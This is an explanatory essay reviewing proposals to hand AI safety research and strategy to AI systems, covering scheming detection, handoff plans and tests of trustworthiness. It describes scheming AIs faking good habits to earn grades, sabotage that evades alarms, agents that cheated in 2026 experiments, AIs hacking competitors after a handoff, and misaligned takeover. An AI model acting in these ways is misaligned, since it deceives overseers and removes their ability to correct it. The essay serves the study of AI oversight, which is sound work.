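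Another commenter thought the scheme would fail even with honest AIs, because several three-month workers can't always replace one six-month worker. Some thinking has to happen in sequence, and information gets lost whenever one worker takes over from another. The commenter said a group called Ought had tried roughly this experiment years earlier without success. Clymer conceded that his scheme was probably far from the best and said he had meant it as an illustration.

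His follow-up, *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, gives a more practical answer. Developers would reward good research habits, such as updating sensibly on evidence, rather than agreement with their own views. Graders would work on questions they had no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment.

The developer could then ask a group of AI advisers whether to deploy a model. The advisers would do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate before giving a joint answer. If they reach better conclusions this way than people would, Clymer thinks the developer should defer to them. In practice, that would give AI the deployment decision, which OpenAI and Anthropic say people make now.

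One reader replied that research habits are also hard to grade, since an AI can learn to look open-minded. Clymer sees scheming as the main weakness, because a scheming AI could appear to seek the truth as long as that earned it good grades.

### What to do after catching a schemer

Habryka, another commenter on Clymer's original post, asked what a developer should do when it detects scheming, because training the AI to stop might mainly teach it to hide better. Clymer suggested using one detection method to check whether training against another had worked. Habryka answered that the developer mostly wouldn't know whether it had removed the scheming or only the warning signs. He compared the post to a plan for a nuclear reactor that covers the cooling towers but leaves out how to stop the uranium from going critical. Clymer was sympathetic and said he planned to write more about the problem.

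Another commenter recommended discarding the model and training a new one by a different method, so that the detector is used only as a check. Suppose half of 100 candidate models are scheming, and the detector catches 80% of the schemers with no false alarms. Sixty models pass, ten of which are scheming. The share of schemers falls from 50% to about 17%, a large improvement that still leaves a one-in-six chance of putting a schemer in charge.

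### The decisions Clymer doesn't assign

Clymer sets conditions for ending human oversight of research, but he doesn't list any decisions that people should keep afterwards. He leaves it to "the developer" to judge whether the conditions hold. He doesn't say whether "the developer" means the researchers, the chief executive or the board, or whether an outside evaluator or a government would have to agree.

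In a reply to the commenter who gave the musician example, Clymer assumes that people could still forbid things they would obviously dislike, such as a takeover, and give the AI further directions on matters they were unsure about. This would require the AI to be corrigible, but he doesn't make corrigibility a separate condition or explain how people would take back authority partway through a deferred task.

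It also matters who directs the AI. Clymer lists a few technology or political leaders permanently holding power among the dangers of superintelligence, but an AI that obeyed such leaders could meet both of his conditions if the staff it replaced would have obeyed them too.

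## At what stage would Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project hand strategy to AI?

Clymer asks when AI should replace human safety researchers. In his Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt considers a larger transfer, in which AIs also decide when to build more capable systems and how to deal with competitors. He would make this transfer once AIs are trustworthy enough and slightly more capable than the job requires, which he thinks is roughly the level of top human experts.

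How long a developer can spend making its AIs trustworthy depends largely on its competitors and on governments. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote an alignment roadmap for a company that is only months ahead of its competitors. It supplements the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), whose main scenario instead gives the world about ten years.

### What full deference transfers

Under full deference, AIs do almost all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors. They also manage risks from outside the company, such as other developers' misaligned AIs, hostile governments and terrorists. Finally, they make the strategic decisions, including how to divide their effort between safety and capability.

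These jobs can conflict. If a competitor is about to deploy a dangerous system, the AIs might build a successor before they are confident of its alignment, because nothing weaker could stop the competitor in time. Greenblatt accepts that this could sometimes reduce overall risk.

Greenblatt imagines a developer giving the AIs a very broad instruction, such as to work out how people can keep control of the future and then do it. Thousands or hundreds of thousands of copies might work on this for months, each at perhaps 50 times human speed. In four months, each copy could do the equivalent of almost 17 years of human work. The AIs could ask people for advice, and the developer could require this on some questions, but people couldn't follow most of the work.

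Some of the work would involve moral choices. Greenblatt gives the example of AIs that lobby a government while a competing AI, which they believe is scheming, uses superhuman persuasion. He asks how much persuasion the lobbying AIs may use in return. He also leaves open how the AIs should treat the law in difficult cases. If a developer hands over strategy before settling such questions, it also leaves the AIs to decide them.

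Greenblatt says that deferring to AI in a rush poses huge risks, and he would much prefer more time. He recommends deferring quickly if developers can't get that time, because he expects people to become too slow to make a growing share of decisions, and safeguards against a misaligned AI to stop working at some level of capability. For most of the post, he assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming, although he thinks it is a large part of the difficulty. His plan for handing over strategy therefore starts after one of the hardest problems in Clymer's plan has been solved.

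### A stage when people keep only the strategy

People can defer to AIs on research before deferring to them on strategy. Greenblatt says that if AIs were trustworthy at everything except strategic choices, people could make those choices until later AIs were ready. For example, the AIs might choose a training method for their successor, run the experiments and judge the results, while people decided whether to build the successor now or spend another month testing.

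At this stage, Greenblatt would also leave people in charge of how to improve the AIs' abilities. An AI with poor judgement may make bad decisions about how to improve it, so people should make the main decisions until AIs are better at making them.

Greenblatt expects this arrangement to soon hold up a lot of the AIs' work. If the AIs work at 50 times human speed and the board takes a week to answer a question, each AI waiting for the answer loses the equivalent of almost a year of human work. He thinks the developer should move to full deference once the AIs are good enough to keep improving how they handle such decisions.

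The board may also have less power than it seems to. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decision-making, and notes that a developer can do one without the other. A board that votes on every strategy still makes the decisions, but it has handed off trust if it relies on the AIs to tell it how dangerous each option is and can't check what they say.

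Kokotajlo explained the purpose of this distinction to a reader of *Types of Handoff to AIs*. He expects that when he criticises a company for planning to hand over to AI, its defenders will answer that the AIs are still in a data centre and people still make all the important decisions. He wants to be able to reply that the company is handing over trust anyway. His distinction resembles the one Aghion and Tirole draw between formal and real authority.

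### The basin of good deference

Greenblatt hopes the first AIs in charge will be aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the AIs they build will be more so. He says such AIs are in the "basin of good deference". He doesn't think the first AIs must be perfectly aligned or wise.

The idea extends an older one about corrigibility. An AI that wants people to be able to correct it should help them make the next AI easier to correct, so a fairly corrigible AI might lead to a very corrigible one. Greenblatt adds wisdom and competence because an obedient AI could still make a catastrophic mistake. For example, it might increase capabilities too quickly and end up trusting a scheming successor.

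Suppose the first AIs miss one in ten serious flaws in their successors. If they put enough effort into better tests, the next generation might miss one in twenty, and the generation after that might miss one in forty. But if they mostly make their successors more capable, flaws may become harder to find while the tests stay the same, and the next generation might miss one in five. Only the first group of AIs would be in the basin, even though both groups could be equally honest.

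Greenblatt says it's unclear how the basin works, how easy it is to enter and whether it is real, though he is fairly confident that something like it exists. If it doesn't, people could still defer to AIs on other tasks, but not on making further deference safe, so they would need another solution. He finds it more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to reach. Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to become harder to supervise as AIs improve, which is a reason to worry about this possibility.

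Staying in the basin also takes time. Greenblatt calls the extra effort a "tax" and measures it as a percentage of the effort needed to reach the same level of capability. If it takes two weeks to build a more capable generation and the tax is 50%, the AIs need one more week to keep that generation trustworthy. He thinks the tax could be negligible or well over 100%. He hopes it will fall as AI labour becomes plentiful, because he expects the work of keeping AIs trustworthy to depend more on thought and less on computing power than capability research does.

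A competitor that skips the extra work gets closer with each generation, unless the AIs find a way to slow it down. For one generation, the lead changes as follows:

lead afterwards = lead before − (tax × building time) + time bought.

Suppose the AIs start with a four-week lead and would normally need two weeks to build the next generation. A tax of 100% doubles that time, so they lose two weeks of their lead. If they also persuade a competitor to adopt a safety method that delays it by a week, they have three weeks left. A second generation on the same terms would leave them with two weeks, and a fourth with none. They could continue indefinitely only if they regained two weeks with each generation.

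Greenblatt guesses that, given a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate amount of lead time, such as one month. He puts a question mark after the figure and says that developers probably won't know how much time the AIs need. The figure also assumes the good start. If the chance of a good start were 50%, a 90% chance of managing the risks afterwards would mean a 45% chance of both.

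### Why hand over just above the minimum

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt argues against waiting for a more capable AI before handing over so much responsibility, mainly because he thinks more capable AIs are more likely to be schemers. People can also check more of the work of an AI that thinks about as well as a top expert, which makes it easier to train the AI to do what they intend.

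A weaker AI would do less harm if somebody stole it or an insider used it to seize power, though Greenblatt thinks these dangers would already be large. He also doubts that developers will always act sensibly on bad news. A company that trains a far more capable AI might deploy it even after finding out that it is scheming, and not training the AI would avoid that risk.

Greenblatt argues that waiting for a smarter AI would do little to speed up the work, because AIs at the level of top experts might already work more than 30 times faster than people, and human preparation would take up most of the time. Suppose people need three months to prepare for the handoff, and the AIs then need the equivalent of one human year to decide whether to build a smarter successor. The total is 3.6 months at 20 times human speed and just over three months at 500 times.

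The answer depends on how much work is left after the handoff. If the equivalent of ten years of work remained, the slower AIs would take six months and the faster ones about a week. That difference could matter a great deal to a developer with a short lead. Greenblatt agrees that a smarter AI might be the better choice if the first AIs could improve themselves only slowly, but thinks such slow improvement is unlikely.

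A more serious problem is that an AI only slightly more capable than the job requires might not exist. Strategy offers few examples to learn from, so an AI may need to learn from each one as efficiently as a top expert does. But such an AI could also train on far more material than anyone could read in a lifetime, and might soon be superhuman at almost everything. Greenblatt guesses that the job doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident, and he says the possibility makes deference substantially less attractive compared with other options.

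Greenblatt also considers how good the AIs' judgement must be, given that human experts disagree strongly about AI risk. He thinks the judgement of many thoughtful people in the field would be good enough, despite their disagreements, because AIs could test several approaches in parallel. The wrong approach might make the work about five times slower, which is tolerable with years to spare but may not be for an AI with a one-month lead.

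### The indifference point

Greenblatt doesn't expect a developer in a hurry to be sure that its AIs have met any particular standard. The developer would have to compare deferring to them with the alternatives. The "indifference point" is where deferring begins to look like the better option, by the developer's best guess.

Suppose deferring to AI today carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. If the only alternative is to let a reckless competitor take the lead, which carries a 60% risk, the developer is past its indifference point. If governments offer to hold everyone back for two years, and the extra research would cut the risk to 15%, the developer hasn't reached that point. The AIs are the same in both cases, so passing the point doesn't show that they are trustworthy. Greenblatt notes that deferring at this point might be extremely risky if time is running out.

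The comparison is wider than Clymer's because it includes the option of waiting. Greenblatt acknowledges that it is also somewhat circular. If a company could show clearly that its AIs were not ready, governments might agree to slow everyone down, which would improve the alternative and so move the indifference point. He therefore wants developers to be able to estimate the danger themselves and also make a convincing case about it.

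### A roadmap for a company with a short lead

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted plans by how much political support they need and how much time they provide for safety work:

- Plan A needs strong international cooperation and provides about ten years.
- Plan B relies on the US government to secure one to three years.
- Plan C uses the leading company's own lead of two to nine months.
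- Plan D covers a company with little interest in the problem, where a small internal team does what it can.

The alignment roadmap is mainly about Plan C, though it considers a wider range of leads, from one to twelve months. Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a responsible company is ahead and that its leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. They also assume these leaders lean towards proceeding and would accept a large risk to win. The roadmap is a very rough draft. They recommend it but don't predict that any company will act so reasonably.

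They divide the plan into four phases.

| Phase | When it ends | What AIs do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | AI makes research labour on AI about three times faster | Assist with research | Research priorities and all major choices |
| Mitigation and elicitation | The company pauses | Much of the safety research, and work to gain more time | What the AIs work on and when to pause |
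| Pause | The company hands over | Safety research on a large scale, under supervision | How long to pause, and whether to hand over or choose another way out |
| Post-handoff | No fixed end | Research, outside risks and strategy | No longer the overall strategy |

The first phase has already begun. It can end when AI is able to do virtually all of the job a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. In the second phase, "elicitation" means getting AIs to work as well as they can, especially on tasks that are hard to check. The AIs would also help the company buy time, for example by designing ways to verify an international agreement or by showing governments what the systems can do.

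AI would probably speed up safety research less than capability research. In one of the roadmap's estimates, the safety speed-up is the capability speed-up raised to the power of 0.6. Safety work would be 1.9 times faster when capability work is 3 times faster, and 5.1 times faster when capability work is 15 times faster.

### When to pause

The company pauses by default when its AIs reach "Min-H" (minimum handoff). At this stage, an AI's general capabilities would be enough for the company to hand off to it if it were also sufficiently aligned. The AI must be able to automate AI research and continue technical safety work, though the company might still need to improve a few of the AI's narrow skills.

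Min-H measures only capability. An AI at this level could be scheming, and handing over to it would then be a disaster. At Min-H, the company stops making its AIs generally more capable because it doesn't yet know whether it can trust the ones it has.

Greenblatt and Larsen would pause at Min-H because AI labour is then very useful for safety work, while greater capabilities would add more danger. A company may find it hard to tell when it has reached that point. Larsen's 80% range for how much AI would speed up AI research at Min-H is 5 to 100 times. If the right figure were 5 times, a company that waited for a 30-times speed-up could pause much too late.

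The company might pause earlier if it had a larger lead and wouldn't need to hurry later. It might also slow down early if China's progress depended mostly on stolen American models, because slowing down would then slow China too. It might continue past Min-H if smarter AIs could do much more safety research and people could still understand it, though Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that people would keep up.

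### Dividing six months of lead

If a company reaches Min-H six months before its nearest competitor, and its AIs then make safety research five times faster, a five-month pause would produce as much research as 25 months at the speed without AI. The company would have one month of its lead left when it handed strategy to the AIs. If it had spent the same five months earlier, when AIs made safety research only twice as fast, it would have got ten months' worth.

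The hardest choice is when to end the pause. Each extra week improves the chance that the AIs are good enough to take over, but leaves them less time afterwards. If the pause lasts p months, the chance of success is

s(p) · m(6 − p),

where s is the chance of a good start and m is the chance that the AIs then manage the remaining risks. In the table below, the 90% comes from Greenblatt's guess about a one-month lead, and the other probabilities are invented.

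| Length of pause | Lead left for the AIs | Chance of a good start | Chance the AIs then succeed | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 45% | 95% | 43% |
| 5 months | 1 month | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 5 months and 3 weeks | 1 week | 63% | 70% | 44% |

With these figures, the company should spend most of its lead on the pause and keep about a month in reserve. If new tests suggest that the AIs are scheming, a longer pause becomes more valuable. If the competitor is only four months behind, a five-month pause would let it get ahead before the handoff.

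After the handoff, the AIs have one month to find a way to keep the world safe for longer. If they find an alignment method that takes few resources, they could share it with competitors, who would have little reason to refuse it. If safety still takes a lot of resources, they might seek regulation that requires every developer to commit them, or try to stay ahead of competitors. Greenblatt and Larsen also list sabotage, including hacking competitors' AI projects, and in an extreme version the leading company could take over the world.

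A company that hands strategy to its AIs also hands them the choice among these options. Sharing a safety method and sabotaging a competitor could both prevent a dangerous AI, but people would judge them very differently. A company that cares which option its AIs choose would need to say so before handing over strategy.

### Other ways out

If the AIs still seem untrustworthy, the company doesn't have to hand over to them. It could stop increasing capabilities, let a competitor overtake it, and put all its resources into safety research for whichever developer eventually did hand over. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self immolation". It would show governments and competitors that the company was serious, but the competitors might not use the research. Greenblatt and Larsen think a chief executive would be quite unlikely to accept this.

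Another option is to copy human minds into computers, where they could work at the speed of AI. People would then not have to trust an AI's judgement on hard-to-check tasks. A very low-confidence estimate in the roadmap is that this might take three to five years with powerful AIs and a huge effort, perhaps costing trillions of dollars. A company with a lead of twelve months or less would run out of time long before then.

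A third route is to use AI to gain a military advantage, which would let people hold competitors back and gain more time. Outside a company's own plan, governments could arrange a pause of several decades in which people did the alignment research themselves. Greenblatt expects emulated minds and a pause that long to be harder to achieve than deference.

Greenblatt and Larsen warn that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. Greenblatt's guess of an over 90% chance of success is consistent with this warning because it applies only after a good start. If Plan C had less than an even chance of success overall, and the AIs succeeded 90% of the time after a good start, the chance of a good start would be below 56%. Most of the risk would therefore come from failing to get a good start.

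### What ten years would change

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's preferred course. In its main scenario, published in July 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

The deal prohibits AI from rapidly improving itself. It also requires data centres that train frontier models to publish their methods, and allows companies in several countries to reach similar levels of capability, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the deal collapses, the two sides destroy computing power built since the deal began, partly through kill switches that each side controls in the other's machines. This should make it less tempting to build up computing power under the deal and then break the agreement.

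The plan starts with a temporary full shutdown. Progress then resumes, but the scenario limits AI to the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035, followed by a formal pause until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, who introduce an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, note that economic growth would still roughly double every year.

AIs would therefore take over strategy at a similar stage to the one in Plan C, but after people had spent years working with AIs of that ability instead of a few months. If alignment were still unsolved in 2040, governments could extend the pause for as long as their deal held. A company with a six-month lead doesn't have that option, because the time it has depends on how quickly its competitors catch up.

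Plan A also changes who can judge whether the AIs are ready. Under Plan C, one company's leaders decide using evidence that outsiders may never see. Under Plan A, researchers elsewhere could read how companies had trained their AIs and look for mistakes. Governments would have more say, but they might not listen to the researchers or the public.

### Criticism of Plan A

Plan A requires a lot from governments. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, describes it as a year-by-year account in which America makes only good choices. One reader objected that such foresight was too unlikely to be worth planning for. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo meant the scenario partly as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes something else, voters can ask whether it leads anywhere better. This is a fair use for an optimistic plan, but it doesn't make the plan more likely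 to happen.

A consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise the scenario thought the handover was too abrupt. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039 and the AIs take over in 2040. The consultant argued that even if experts agreed this was safe, most people would not have time to understand it and consent. The consultant also worried that international regulators would run the handover, and thought the citizens of each country should decide how much influence to give AI.

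The consultant advised the project to remove all the dates after the deal, since nobody can know how quickly alignment research will progress. With "2040" in the title, many people may hear only that the project recommends giving power to AI by that year. This criticism seems right, and the project could have kept its conditions for the handover and left the date open.

The same critic argued that the project too readily assumes AI will improve in a sudden burst, given how small AI's effect on the world has been compared with its test results. Kokotajlo disagreed and cited his forecasting record. He added that using AI to speed up AI research is itself a real-world effect, and probably the most important one. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index gives his reply some support, though it doesn't show that a sudden burst will follow.

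Other readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the deal would not slow research enough. One feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict what researchers may tell one another. An author answered that such restrictions might help but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter asked what would happen if both governments secretly learned of such an algorithm, since each could then break the deal without the other noticing.

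Openness might also slow research less than the scenario suggests. A reader reported that one of the authors, Romeo Dean, had conceded in an interview that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, since researchers may like publishing and may be more willing to join companies that allow it.

Another critic doubted that regulators could do even that. He imagined an Indian company publishing a training method that makes its AI slightly better. European and American companies copy the method before American officials have asked about it. A month later, tests suggest that it makes scheming more likely, but the president is busy with a war and an environmental conference. The critic would instead dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, because governments can find and count machines more easily than ideas.

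An author replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. He worried about a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would have a greater advantage if nobody else had many. The critic thought spies would probably find the project, and that its chips would wear out in about five years. If the aim is more time before AIs take over, destroying the chip industry might provide it more reliably than Plan A, but with much greater immediate losses.

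A commenter also questioned the handover itself, saying that the scenario includes AIs wise enough to help answer moral questions, such as what counts as torture, but doesn't explain how they became so wise. An author agreed that this kind of competence might be very difficult to achieve and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. He expected progress to come from many years with AIs at about human level and many people working with them. Extra time makes progress more plausible, but people would still need a way to recognise good judgement on questions they can't answer themselves.

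## What tests would show that an AI can be trusted with more decisions?

People can judge research by examining the work (which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation) or whoever produced it (process-focused evaluation). A physicist can check the accuracy of a string theory textbook by working through the equations, while someone who knows no physics can look up the professors who wrote it and ask who reviewed it.

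Most judgements combine the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an employer's code review can catch honest mistakes but not a bug that the employee hid on purpose. The review is enough if the employer also has good evidence that the employee isn't hiding anything, but it is worth much less without that evidence.

A developer that lets an AI make more decisions will check fewer of its results, so the developer needs better evidence about the AI itself. Most of the tests that Clymer and Greenblatt propose are meant to provide this evidence. People give the AI work they can check, then use its performance to predict how it will do on work they can't.

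### Why alignment research may be harder to judge

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is "number go up" research, where everyone can see whether a measurement, such as a model's accuracy in predicting text, has improved. Normal science takes more judgement, but experiments expose many mistakes and mathematicians can check proofs. People doing conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the far future, can't rely on experiments or proofs. They can only think and argue, and their disagreements tend to last.

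Alignment research includes "number go up" work, normal science and conceptual research. Reducing how often a model flatters its users is "number go up" work, and finding out which part of its training caused the flattery is normal science. Deciding whether fifty such findings make the next model safe is partly conceptual, because no safe experiment can settle the question.

Mistakes in alignment research can also do more harm than mistakes in capability research, since a company can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second attempt after trusting false evidence that a model is safe. A reader of Carlsmith's essay added that errors about capability eventually get corrected because a company can see whether its AI earns money, while assessments of alignment always depend on human judgement. The reader thought capability research might be easier to automate, however hard people worked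 on alignment.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies also want AI to do biology and physics, which gives them a commercial reason to get better at judging research. But they may do so too late. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so the result of testing whether an AI matches the best human experts depends on who chooses the experts.

### Trial work beside human staff

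The most direct test is to let the AI do the job while people still check it. Clymer proposes that researchers work with the AI for several months to see whether it is more competent, reliable and wise than human staff, even when people try hard to make it misbehave. Staff could also record how often they improve on its suggestions and how often they accept them unchanged.

The tasks are realistic, but a rising acceptance rate could mean either that the AI has improved or that staff have stopped reading closely. Having colleagues plant faults and count how many the staff catch would help show which is happening. Suppose staff reject 2% of the AI's proposals as faulty, but catch only a quarter of the planted faults. If the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones, about 8% of the proposals are faulty. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar exercise, in which one team has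 an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help.

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt points out that work trials suit people better than AIs. An employer who watches a new colleague for a month can infer a lot because she knows how people vary. She has much less experience of how AIs vary, and a developer that keeps adjusting an AI's training may produce combinations of skills and habits nobody has seen before. Some problems may also take so long to appear that a work trial is an expensive way to find them.

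Developers already run an informal version of this test, since their staff work with AI agents every day. Anthropic tested one part of it by comparing Claude's suggested next steps with its researchers'. Bowkis and colleagues propose a fuller version, in which an agent would receive the notes, code and drafts from a finished project up to some point and continue the work from there. People would then compare its progress with the original team's.

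### Rediscovering withheld results

Clymer's next test makes up for a new AI's lack of a track record. The developer removes the AI safety research of 2024 from the training data and asks the AI to make progress from earlier work. If the AI reproduces many of the same results much faster than people did, it can probably manage long projects. Clymer expects the cost to limit developers to a few such tests.

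The withheld results can easily leak, because later papers, blog posts and code refer to them. If filtering is too difficult, Greenblatt suggests using data from before a very early cutoff, or training a separate model from scratch.

Several 2026 tests avoid retraining. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) asks agents to rediscover published findings and scores their claims by

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper and R is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. If a paper has four findings and an agent makes six claims, three of which match, P is 0.5, R is 0.75 and the score is 0.6. To see whether models were remembering the papers, the researchers compared papers from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Models had no consistent advantage on the older papers. The samples were small and the cutoffs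 approximate, so some effect of memory is still possible.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) tested Station, a system in which agents research a question without central direction. The agents recovered meaningful findings without internet access or the original papers. Those findings might have been in the models' training data, but in separate exploratory tasks, the agents also reached results that matched work released after the models' training cutoffs, which is harder to explain by memory.

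An agent can also do well by guessing. *BioStudyBench* (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers published after its training cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, but where a study had found an effect, it predicted the direction and statistical significance correctly 83% of the time. Scientists tend to study a drug when they have some reason to expect that it works, so the result can often be guessed from the question. If an agent scored 88% on such findings after analysing the data, the analysis might account for only five percentage points of that score.

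*BioStudyBench* includes a paired run without data to record what the model would have guessed. The agent's search tools return only records from before its cutoff, and an audit checks the logs.

A good score on any of these tests shows that an agent can reach a known answer. An agent that finds something better may score too low, since a correct claim that isn't in the paper lowers P just as a false one does. The tests also cover only individual findings, while the AI in Clymer's proposal would have to choose its own questions and make a year's progress in a whole field. Nobody appears to have published a test with a year of safety research removed.

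### String theory and unpublished research

A developer could instead give the AI a long project in a field that people know better. Greenblatt suggests string theory, because people have already done a lot of it. The AI would start from an early stage of the field, with later work removed from its training data. Physicists would then judge how far it got and whether its choices were sensible. He thinks such tests would be the most thorough, though they could be a nuisance to set up.

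Clymer proposes using a string theory project to test the safeguards around the AI. The developer gives the AI data up to 2021 and asks it to make three years of progress. The developer then tries to get it to sabotage the project without setting off an alarm. A developer that caught every attempt would have some reason to trust its safeguards even if the AI was misaligned. Clymer warns that such a test could take several years' worth of AI labour.

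String theory is a useful comparison for conceptual alignment research because experiments settle few disputes in either field. For the same reason, a string theory project is harder to grade than a chemistry project, although physicists can check the mathematics. An AI that does excellent physics may still be poor at deciding when to build a more powerful successor. Greenblatt says strategic judgement is harder to test with examples from the past.

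He finds unpublished research particularly interesting for this reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, have unreleased conceptual work, which may resemble the research AIs would take over that is hardest to check. A developer could ask an AI the same questions and see whether it reproduced or improved on the findings.

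The AI is less likely to have seen the answers, but nobody knows for certain that the answers are right. An AI that disagreed with MIRI might be wrong, or it might have found a mistake in MIRI's work. The graders would probably be the people who did the original work, and they may prefer their own approach.

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues with two unpublished papers was a small version of this test. The original authors rejected the agents' papers but considered a few minor findings relevant. In a survey, the median respondent had given the agents a 60% chance of doing at least that well. In pilot runs, the agents settled on an approach too soon. The team then asked them to spend a minimum time exploring, but they still committed too early, so the instruction evidently didn't give them the judgement to explore well. No comparable test with the conceptual work of MIRI or CLR seems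 to exist.

### Exams, temptations and forecasts

Some tests are much easier to run. Clymer would interview AIs as an employer interviews applicants, and he expects to learn a lot from it, partly because the most capable people he knows are also great talkers. Talking well is weaker evidence of capability in a language model, which has had far more training in conversation than in running a research programme. Greenblatt suggests exams on narrow conceptual problems and on unusual cases where the AI has to apply its rules of behaviour.

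Exams are best for comparing versions of an AI. If a change in training raises the score from 60 to 70, the AI has probably improved at something, but the score doesn't show whether it is good enough to run a project. Greenblatt would use tests that take few resources for daily work and occasionally check them against tests that take more. If graders reward answers for resembling a human expert's, they may also train the AI to repeat the expert's errors.

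Other tests give the AI a chance to cheat. For example, an agent assigned to make a model more honest might find a file containing the test answers, with no sign that anyone is watching. The developer checks whether the agent uses the file. Greenblatt expects such tests to catch some types of misalignment quickly, especially in an AI that mainly pursues a high score. In the 2026 experiments, agents cheated in similar ways without anyone setting a trap.

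A clean record may mean less than it seems to. If an AI cheats with probability p each time, the chance that it never cheats in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 300, the chance of seeing no cheating is about 5%. So 300 honest trials are reasonable evidence that the AI cheats less than 1% of the time in similar situations. But an AI that makes 10,000 such decisions a day could still cheat almost a hundred times daily. It may also behave differently in real work if it can easily recognise the tests. Greenblatt mentions deceiving the AI about its tests, even to the point of building an entire fake world for it.

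People can check a forecast against what happens, even if they couldn't have made it themselves. Greenblatt would give a huge amount of computing power to an AI that had never trained on forecasting and ask it to predict events as accurately as it could. To do this well, the AI might train a copy of itself on past events, combine several methods and work out which to trust. This resembles the judgement that strategy requires. But if the developer trains the AI on forecasting first, a good result may show only that it has learned this task.

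Bowkis and colleagues would test an AI on groups of related events. Suppose two safety methods each have a 10% chance of failing. They would fail together 1% of the time if their failures were independent, but perhaps 8% of the time if they shared a weakness. A developer combining evidence about a new model needs to know this joint risk, and an AI could be perfectly calibrated about each method yet underestimate it eightfold. *rTaste* covers only small experiments, so Greenblatt's larger test and the related-events test seem to remain proposals.

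### Extrapolating from weaker oversight

All these tests use work that people can check to some extent, so a developer still has to predict how the AI will behave when people can't check its work. Carlsmith describes a simple way to study this. If people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. Its performance there is some evidence of how it would do on level 3.

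In Greenblatt's version, the developer deliberately trains one AI with poor supervision and others with better supervision, and also varies the length of the training tasks. It then gives all of them longer projects that are harder to check, varying both the length and the difficulty. Experts review the results as thoroughly as they can, and the developer looks for a pattern.

The figures below are invented. They give the share of projects in which the thorough review finds no serious fault, for three AIs trained only on one-day tasks.

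| Supervision in training | One-day projects | One-week projects | One-month projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, one hour per task | 95% | 84% | 62% |
| Experts, one hour per task | 96% | 91% | 80% |
| Experts, one day per task | 97% | 95% | 91% |

The three AIs look almost equally good on one-day projects, but the one with the weakest supervision is far worse on one-month projects, so a developer that ran only short tests would miss the difference. Even the best of the three might do badly on a ten-year project, because a day of expert attention may be as inadequate for that as an hour from a student is for a one-month project. Greenblatt hopes for a training method that gives good results almost regardless of the quality of supervision, which would make the rows in the table nearly the same.

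The same approach can show whether a developer has been choosing AIs that merely please their graders. The developer could use quick reviews to pick the best of twenty training methods, then review the winner's work thoroughly. If the winner's score falls by much more than ordinary grading errors would explain, the quick reviews favored something other than good work.

Greenblatt doesn't expect real results to be this tidy, and the pattern could change just beyond the point where people can check. Bowkis and colleagues describe a possible failure in which a developer trains an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the AI learns to predict the results of bad tests, and nobody can grade its new experiments well enough to notice. The weak-to-strong experiment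 of April 2026 addressed a related problem, but nobody seems to have published the full test that Greenblatt describes.

### A five-week test of five years' work

An AI in charge of research might do the equivalent of decades of human work, so a developer who tested it for only an afternoon would have to guess at much of its later behavior. Greenblatt suggests that a developer could make time for a test lasting a fifth as long as the AI would have after the handoff.

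Suppose the AI would have six months and works at 50 times human speed. Each copy would then do

6 months × 50 = 300 months = 25 years

of work. A fifth of six months is about five weeks, in which each copy does five years of work. The developer then has to extrapolate from five years to 25, a factor of five.

A test this long is hard to repeat. If the AI fails, the developer has to change something and wait another five weeks, so a company with a five-month pause could fit in about four tests one after another. The company could run several at once, but that takes computing power from other safety work. The developer also can't let the AI do the most dangerous parts of the job, such as training a more powerful AI, until earlier tests suggest it would be reasonably safe, so the test may leave out some of the decisions that matter most.

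Greenblatt thinks the main difficulty is checking the result. A program can be quick to test, but five years of conceptual research may contain long arguments that a reviewer can't follow without the background the AI built up along the way. If people can review work r times as fast as they could do it themselves, reviewing one copy's work takes

5 / r years.

If people can review the work no faster than they could do it themselves, the review takes five years. If they can review it ten times faster, the review takes six months, which could use up a leading company's entire head start. To finish in the five weeks that the test took, they would have to review the work 50 times faster than they could do it. More reviewers would help only if they could divide the work without losing track of how the parts fit together.

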